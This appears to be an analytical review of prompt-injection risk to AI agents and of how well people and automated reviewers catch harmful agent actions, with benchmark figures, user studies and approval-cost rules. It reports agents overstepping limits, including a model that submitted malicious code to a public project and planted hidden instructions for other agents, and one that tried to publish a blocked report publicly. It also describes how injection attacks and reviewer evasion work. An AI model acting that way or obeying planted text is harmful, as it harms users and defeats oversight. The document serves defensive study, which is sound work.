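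Gray Swan is a better source than most because it does not sell the models it tests. It told reporters that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, although it is developing 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. It keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Developers' own reports are much harder to compare. In June, VentureBeat reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish about prompt injection and found that they used different tests and different kinds of document.

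The attacks in Gray Swan's tests come from its public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. Staff from the vendors OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, co-wrote the full paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

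The competitors' best attacks make a demanding benchmark, but for any model released later, they are again a fixed list. Opus 5's 2.0% is the rate for an attacker who has 15 good attacks written for other models, and an attacker who studies Opus 5 itself may do better. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned in December that attackers were becoming more sophisticated and now used long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions.

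Anthropic also runs its own browser test with 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode on. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better than Opus 5 without safeguards, at 0.93%, though it had done nearly three times worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. A model's rank on one test is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another, and a firm would learn more from testing attacks on its own set-up than from either benchmark.

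Security companies also have reasons to publish alarming results. PromptArmor sells protection against prompt injection, so it has a commercial interest in its findings, as Anthropic does because it sells agents. PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach*, which tests agents on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. However, Gray Swan's 2.5% result shows that others have also attacked the model successfully.

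### The Trajectory Labs test

The most favourable evidence for letting agents run without approvals is the test that Anthropic cited when it made auto mode the default. Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each scenario ran ten times for each model and setting, for a total of 720 attempts per combination. An attack counted as successful only if it would have led to an irreversible and harmful action, such as financial fraud or leaking private data.

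| Agent and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The percentages correspond to successes in 42 of 720 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 137 of 720 with full access. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

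Without auto mode, the Claude models in this test already resisted all but about two attacks, so the drop to none with auto mode could easily be chance. The result is good evidence that the models themselves are hard to hijack, but very weak evidence that the automated reviewer would stop an attack that got past the model. OpenAI's reviewer had many more attacks to catch, and it cut the number that succeeded by about 70%.

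The comparison between the two companies is imperfect. Both agents used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a slightly lower one. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

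A more serious limitation is that the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. In one respect this makes Claude's result more impressive, since attacks tuned to one Claude model might carry over to the next. But developers also learn from attacks on their older models, and nobody revised these attacks after seeing how the newer models responded. The test therefore does not meet the standard set by *The Attacker Moves Second*, that attackers adapt to the defence they face, even though Nicholas Carlini, a lead author of that paper, contributed to Anthropic's article.

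Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem for users of Claude Code, but asked for "more independent confirmation". He had predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster for programming agents comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and said he would be glad to be wrong. He also described an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions call for installing a helper program before running the tests, which is a normal requirement, but the helper is malicious. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to get harmful code past auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison agreed with a reader that this was not strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction, though the distinction would matter little to a user whose files were stolen.

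### What zero successes can establish

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate reasonably consistent with the result, which is about 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, this is about 0.4%.

However, the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same attack on the same model are likely to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%. The right figure is probably between that and the limit for 720 independent attempts. Both limits also depend on the 72 scenarios being a fair sample of the attacks a firm will face, and no statistical method can correct for an unfair sample.

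Even a very low success rate can make at least one hijacking likely over many attacks. At 0.09% per attack, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attacks is 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. But that rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes in 2,160 attacks. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.33%, which would put the chance of a success in 1,000 attacks anywhere from about 11% to 96%.

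Real attacks are not independent either. If a thief sends the same message to 1,000 firms that use the same model with similar instructions, the model will probably respond similarly each time. The thief can expect 0.9 successes on average whether the responses are independent or identical. Independent responses would usually lead to at most two victims, while identical responses would create a very small chance of robbing all 1,000 firms at once. Insurers worry more about simultaneous losses because they cannot spread them across customers.

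The average success rate is also a better guide to attackers who send untested messages than to a thief who tests messages in private and sends only one that works, against whom it hardly matters. The thief may only need to test on a different model, since between 15% and 50% of attacks in the competition that Zou describes also worked on other models.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

The challenge in which about 2,000 people failed to extract a secret from an email assistant avoids some of these problems, because the attackers were real people free to invent any attack. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written by the challenge's organiser, describes the first 4,000 emails, from 1,600 senders. The assistant, called Fiu, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-source agent software OpenClaw. Its 15 lines of security instructions told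 it never to reveal the contents of one file, and never to follow emailed instructions to run commands or change its own files.

People sent Fiu fake emergencies, fake audits, a message from "you from the future" and requests in several languages. Crude attacks failed at once. Irarrázaval thought fake support tickets and messages impersonating administrators came closer to working, but they failed too. This is encouraging because Fiu had no automated reviewer and any firm could write its instructions in a few minutes.

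Several features of the challenge made it easier for Fiu than real work would be. People sent 6,000 emails in total, about three each on average, and these were mostly single messages with no conversation. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu also began to skip emails as obvious injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its notes that the volume suggested a security exercise. An assistant in an ordinary office would not have this warning, because it would see one malicious message among hundreds of genuine ones.

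Fiu's task was also unusually clear-cut. No legitimate email would require it to reveal the secret, so it could refuse every such request and still do its job. The invoice assistant has to pay suppliers, so it cannot refuse every payment request, and an attacker only has to change where one payment goes. The challenge therefore shows that a capable model can keep to an absolute prohibition under heavy but mostly unsophisticated attack. It is much weaker evidence of how a model handles actions that are only sometimes appropriate.

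### Flaws and harm outside the laboratory

Researchers regularly find ways to hijack products that people already use. In July 2026, Willison described how Håkon Måløy had turned an injection against Microsoft's Copilot for Word into a worm, a program that copies itself. Hidden instructions in one document made Copilot alter the document a user was writing and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who used the new document as source material could spread the instructions further, even if the original had disappeared. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published, but still had no fix for the whole class of attack. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web tool would have been hard to spot, because the website showed its malicious page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

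These were demonstrations. They prove that an attack was possible on a real product, but not that a criminal ever used it.

Some experiments have reached real users. In January 2026, a researcher named O'Reilly published an add-on for Moltbot, the agent software later renamed OpenClaw, that promised to help people think like Elon Musk. 404 Media reports that when people used it, it displayed a harmless message telling them they had been hacked. O'Reilly had also added 4,000 fake downloads to make the add-on look popular. If the add-on had contained malicious code, that code could have reached anything the agent had access to. This too is related to prompt injection but distinct from it, since the users had installed the attacker's code themselves.

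Agents can also plant injections. In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills, and in 19 cases they took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious case, according to Willison, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly treated a public software project as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and hid instructions for other programming agents in a bug report. The institute said that the attempts failed and that, as far as it knew, nobody was harmed. It had turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users' agents are less likely to do this. But writing and testing injections takes patient work, which agents could do at low cost.

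Attackers who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot harmed real people, but they spoke to the chatbot directly instead of planting text for it to find.

Known incidents are a poor measure of how often hijacking happens, because a successful attack may leave no sign. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, attackers had to hijack the agent and hide it from the user, and they succeeded against all 13 models. A firm whose assistant pays a thief may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. On the other hand, criminals may not exploit a flaw just because it has been disclosed. Business email compromise already works on human clerks, so many may see no reason to learn a new technique until more firms let agents make payments.

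To estimate its own risk, a firm needs to know how many attacks it will receive and how often each succeeds, but laboratory tests measure only the success rate. If an invoice assistant reads 20,000 messages a year and one in 2,000 carries a competent attack, it faces ten attacks a year. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year is about 2%. At the 5.83% measured for GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, it is about 45%. If each success costs $50,000, the expected annual loss is $1,000 in the first case and about $29,000 in the second. If attacks become ten times as common, both losses grow tenfold with the same models.

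## How well people and automated checks catch harmful actions

When an agent follows a planted instruction and proposes a harmful action, a person or an automated reviewer can still refuse it. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of them. This is strong evidence that software is better than people at screening hundreds of routine prompts, but much weaker evidence that it would do better than a bookkeeper who gets one request a month to change a supplier's account number.

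### The study of 1,053 testers

Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who were told they were joining a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, because only the text on the screen changed. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

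Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, from which the other figures follow:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the software reviewer would have helped very little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they mostly missed the same commands it did.

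Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. But even the fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of why testers approved so many. The decline may also be partly due to differences between the groups, because people who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and the late group may therefore have included more testers who were careless from the start.

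The testers had little reason to be careful, because a bad command could not have harmed anything they owned. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, though. The study also can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who didn't understand it or assumed the test environment was safe. An engineer who would have to repair the damage might do much better.

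The 89% catch rate alone does not show how well the reviewer distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones, because a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. The company also paid for the study and published it to announce a change to its own product. Willison, who has no stake in the product, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

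### What approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, also approved 99% of requests (713 of 720) in the company's snapshot. The tester study is better evidence because it measured how people responded to harmful requests.

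Rejected plans are also a poor measure of vigilance, because people often reject a plan just to get a different one. The rise from 93% to 97% could come from more fatigue, agents that propose fewer bad actions, or a change in who uses the product.

Software can also misinterpret users' approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that turned such approvals into a standing permission would keep allowing actions that users had approved only because they were tired of being asked.

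Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They write that users become "OK-button machines" because a request to reorganise one part of a program can produce dozens of prompts. They compare this with web browsers, where users clicked through more than 90% of certain security warnings without reading them.

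### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, long before language models existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) to support the point that people rely too heavily on summaries they cannot verify. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes related findings that people monitor reliable automation less, and that when they hand over routine work they lose the practice they need to step in. People may therefore supervise an agent less well as it becomes more reliable.

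Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the supplied checks caught in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. Although the instructions said that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

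Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Visible failures seemed to make programmers more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

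The effect of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, the programmers saw which of their solutions had worked, and in the second half they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Practice could explain some of the improvement. These were ordinary bugs in finished code, not attacks, but an approver faces a similar problem when a harmful action looks like a normal step.

People do even worse when they have no reason to expect an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, using agents the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, only 8.6% of those who had seen a general disclaimer at the start reported noticing anything unusual. An alert that interrupted people when the output looked suspicious raised this to 25.0%. Before the tasks, 76% had said they often checked AI output. Technical professionals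 did no better than other participants.

Some of these attacks left little to notice. One compromised mail agent, for example, sent out private information and then deleted the message. The 8.6% therefore reflects missing evidence as well as inattention. Participants were also judging results rather than approving each action. For the invoice assistant, this suggests that a bookkeeper who sees only "all invoices paid" will rarely suspect anything.

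Making an agent's work easier to read may not help people judge it more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned how a web-browsing agent's steps are displayed. In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new design that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

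### People whose only job is to supervise

People refuse an agent's actions far more often when supervising is their only task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

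People who had to approve every action blocked the seven unrequested ones 59.6% of the time. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The unrequested action they approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. They blocked the other six 68% of the time.

For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. This group answered fewer prompts, which saved effort, but it blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. The session was too short for much fatigue to develop, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

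A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, such as whether the agent could spend money. They blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Writing rules in advance did not make them stricter when the agent asked.

The information in an approval prompt also affects the user's decision. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report. It then asks the user for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

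They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
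| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about 4 more. Better prompts also take longer to review. If a batch of forty invoices produced 300 prompts, reviewing them at 33 seconds each would take nearly three hours, so this much care is practical only if prompts are rare.

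In both studies, people refused a much larger share of harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did, although many of the requests were less obviously dangerous. Their only job was to supervise, they had few decisions to make, and they knew or could see what the user wanted. So the 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human ability. But the studies' conditions also made harmful requests easier to catch. Half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were harmful, and someone who expects one harmful request in a thousand will probably look less closely. None of these studies measured how well experienced engineers protect systems they are responsible for.

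*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but people's ability to stop such actions once they appeared did not improve as much. This suggests that people prevent more harm by shaping the work beforehand than by catching bad steps as they happen.

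Researchers have also manipulated approval dialogs so that a person may approve one action while the system runs another, according to work that Hossain and colleagues cite.

### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic described its automated reviewer in detail in March 2026. It works in six steps:

1. Before a tool result reaches the agent, a separate detector scans it for attempts to take control. If the detector finds one, it adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should keep to the user's request. The agent still receives the content.
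2. When the agent proposes an action, the harness first applies fixed rules. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project. The user's narrow permission rules still apply, but the harness suspends any that would allow arbitrary code.
3. A model acts as a fast filter for the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It answers only whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt.
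4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same evidence again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If the model blocks the action, the harness tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way without working around the block.
6. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the harness ends the session.

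In steps 3 and 4, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so they can't sway the reviewing model toward approving a bad action. It also removes tool results, which is where planted text usually arrives. Anthropic's example is a file containing an instruction to send secret keys to a website "for validation". The reviewing model doesn't receive the file's contents, but it can still detect that the user's messages contain no request to send keys anywhere.

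Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. The reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's explanations and the tool results. When Anthropic left those out and also removed the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

In the invoice case, the reviewer would receive the bookkeeper's request to pay the invoices that are due and the proposed change to the supplier's account number. The bookkeeper never mentioned changing a record, so the reviewer has good reason to block the change, even without reading the attacker's paragraph. It would have the same reason to block a genuine change of bank. If the assistant instead paid the new account directly, the reviewer would receive the account number but not whether it came from the supplier's record or a stranger's email, which is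 information that taint tracking keeps.

The reviewer has more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, searching stored credentials for any the agent could use, and bypassing a team's safety checks. By August, Anthropic had also given it information about whether an upload would go to a public or private place, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic had designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asked. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewer blocked the attempt.

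### What the automated reviewer gets wrong

In March, Anthropic published results for the fast filter alone and for the filter followed by written reasoning:

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

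The second step cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also lets through two to three times as many harmful actions. A firm more worried about theft than delay might prefer the filter alone.

Even if a reviewer blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks may be mistakes, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. A reviewer that misses 17% of the harmful actions blocks about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks are false alarms. A false alarm matters little when the agent finds another way to do the task. It could matter more if the agent asks the user to override the block, because users who find that most blocks are mistakes may stop checking them.

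The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared project.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. People doing real work may therefore have caught some of them, perhaps including some that the reviewer missed, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

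The reviewer has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

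Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to expose failures. It may also be too low for a determined attacker. The versions before and after the changes were tested on the same attacks in the separate set, so the comparison does not show how the new version would handle attacks revised to beat it.

Results are much worse when the user's permission is unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the March version on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the system let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's permission. One reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer. An agent that could not delete something with a command could sometimes get the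 same effect by editing a file.

Of the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. It therefore blocked about 30% of actions whether or not the user had authorised them, which is no better than guessing. Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous tasks and say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. But real users often give vague instructions, so the weakness matters outside the test too.

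A reviewer that sees only a command's text also can't always tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for deleting old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a program that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with one in which the same command ran a harmless program.

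The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time without any approval step, and 62.7% of the time with Claude Code's auto mode using an OpenAI model as the reviewer. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, reports the changes to the reviewing model, and undoes them if the model rejects them. Caper cut harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without the report of changes, the same reviewing model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the twins.

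Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this test, and they did not try attacks built to appear harmless during the trial run. The approach also works only for actions that software can undo, which excludes payments, for example. For files, the result probably applies to people as well, because a person who sees only the command can't tell the twins apart.

Tracking where information came from can also help catch harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, blocking the actions the monitor flagged cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%.

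Researchers have also misled Claude Code's automated reviewer into allowing harmful code, as Willison reports.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual and automated approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm rating of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Unrequested harm rated 7 or higher occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

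This evidence comes from actual work, unlike the tester study's. But the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the systems caught all the harmful sessions but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and set off more false alarms. The bias could also run in the other direction, in which case auto mode would be safer than the percentages suggest.

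Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed, because about half of Claude Code's command-line users have rules that allow some commands to run without asking. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. To compare the modes fairly, Anthropic could grade a random sample of all sessions and adjust for the kind and amount of work in each.

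### When the reviewer is also a model

Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another creates a circular dependency, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer in the same way. Even without an attacker, the two may share blind spots. If an agent wrongly interprets "clean up" to include deleting shared files, a reviewer with similar training may make the same mistake.

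The benefit of a second check depends on how independent its failures are from the agent's. Suppose planted text hijacks the agent in 2% of attacks, and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If the failures are unrelated, 0.2% of attacks succeed. If every attack that fools the agent also fools the reviewer, the figure stays at 2%. A miss rate measured on ordinary dangerous commands does not show which case is closer to the truth. In the Trajectory Labs test, OpenAI's reviewer helped substantially, stopping about 70% of the injections that would otherwise have worked, but it still missed about 30%.

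One argument for using a separate reviewer is that it has an easier job than the agent and works from different evidence. Anthropic's reviewer does not read the web page or email that misled the agent, and only has to decide whether the user authorised one action. An attacker must get past the detector, hijack the agent and make it propose something that still looks authorised. This argument is good for crude attacks but less convincing when the harmful action closely resembles the user's request, as a payment to the wrong account does. The reviewer also reads the text of the proposed action, which the attacker can influence.

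A developer could use a reviewer model from another company so that the agent and its reviewer share fewer weaknesses. That would help only partly, since attacks written for one model often work on others.

Wang and colleagues also argue that industry practice supports human involvement, since none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone to decide what was safe. Anthropic later made automated review its default, which weakens that argument. Their stronger argument is that a model, however capable, cannot know a preference the user never expressed.

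People have this information, but they need to use it. The testers who clicked through prompts would have caught almost nothing that the automated reviewer missed, while a bookkeeper who phones the supplier before approving a new account number would catch much more.

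## Which actions should wait for a person

An approval prompt costs something every time it appears, but it prevents harm only when the proposed action is harmful and the person notices. A firm can therefore decide action by action, and ask when:

chance the action is harmful × chance the reviewer catches it × loss if it goes ahead > cost of asking

The cost of asking includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and the trouble caused when the reviewer refuses a good action by mistake.

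### When a prompt pays for itself

Suppose that one in 10,000 payments of some kind is fraudulent, that each fraud costs $50,000, and that reading an approval prompt takes $0.50 of staff time. Without review, the firm loses an average of $5 per payment, so review saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of frauds. A reviewer who catches 17% saves $0.85 per prompt, but one who catches 5% saves only $0.25, and the firm would do better not to ask for approval.

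Anthropic's testers refused roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue caused most of that fall, needless prompts can make the important ones much less useful. To illustrate with an invented fraud rate and costs, suppose one in 500 requests to change a supplier's account number is fraudulent, and each unchecked request costs the firm $100 on average. At those refusal rates, a fresh reviewer would save $17 per request and a tired one $5. Fifty needless prompts earlier in the day would then cost the firm $25 in reading time and $12 in lost protection on each later request.

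Wrong refusals can also make review cost more than it saves. If the reviewer refuses 2% of good payments and each refusal costs $20 to sort out, the average cost per prompt rises by about $0.40 to $0.90, which is more than the $0.85 saved. The volunteers studied by Hossain and colleagues refused between 8% and 14% of harmless requests, so wrong refusals can easily cost more than the time spent reading prompts.

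The firm has to decide how thoroughly to check as well as whether to check, because a more expensive check may be better. If phoning the supplier costs $10 and catches 90% of fraudulent account changes, it saves $90 per request, while a fresh reviewer who only reads the prompt saves $17.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is cheaper when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that a value is correct, *r* is the probability that an error remains after review, *c* is the cost of a review, and *L* is the cost of an error. The confidence threshold therefore has to vary from value to value, because a wrong account number costs far more than a wrong description.

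Firms rarely know how good their reviewers are. Lonkar recommends measuring how often reviewers accept known machine errors. A firm could test how they handle fraud in a similar way, by occasionally planting a fake request to change a supplier's account number and recording whether anyone phones the supplier.

### What the rule omits

Two actions can have the same expected loss even if only one could ruin a firm. A one in ten chance of losing $50 and a one in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 both cost $5 on average. A firm with $40,000 in the bank can survive the $50 loss many times over, but a single $50,000 fraud would close it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore lets the agent proceed only if the expected loss is low enough and the chance of a large loss is also below a set level.

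Suppose the firm will accept at most a one in 100,000 chance of losing $50,000 on any payment. The payments in the example carry a risk of ten in 100,000, which is too high. A reviewer who catches 17% of frauds reduces the risk only to 8.3 in 100,000, which is still above the limit. The firm needs a much better check for losses of this size, or a way to make the loss smaller.

The rule also lets the firm choose which losses to count. A hijacked assistant could leak a supplier's bank details or send fraudulent messages to customers. The firm should include losses to suppliers and customers, who gain nothing from the time it saves on reviews.

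A more serious problem is that attackers can change the numbers in the formula. They can send the fraudulent message at the end of the month, when the bookkeeper has already approved fifty actions and catches only 5% of frauds. If payments over $1,000 need approval, they can ask for $990 ten times. If a firm stops checking some kind of action because attacks on it are rare, those attacks become more attractive. The firm should therefore estimate the chance of harm assuming attackers know which actions it checks.

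The calculation works better for ordinary mistakes, which do not adapt to the checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models where to place checks in a long task to minimise the total expected time. If users check late, they have to find the error, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. If they check constantly, they might as well do the task themselves. In a test with 48 people, checks at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the model assumes that redoing the work repairs the damage. Users have to check a payment before the money leaves, wherever that step falls in the task.

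### Sorting actions without exact probabilities

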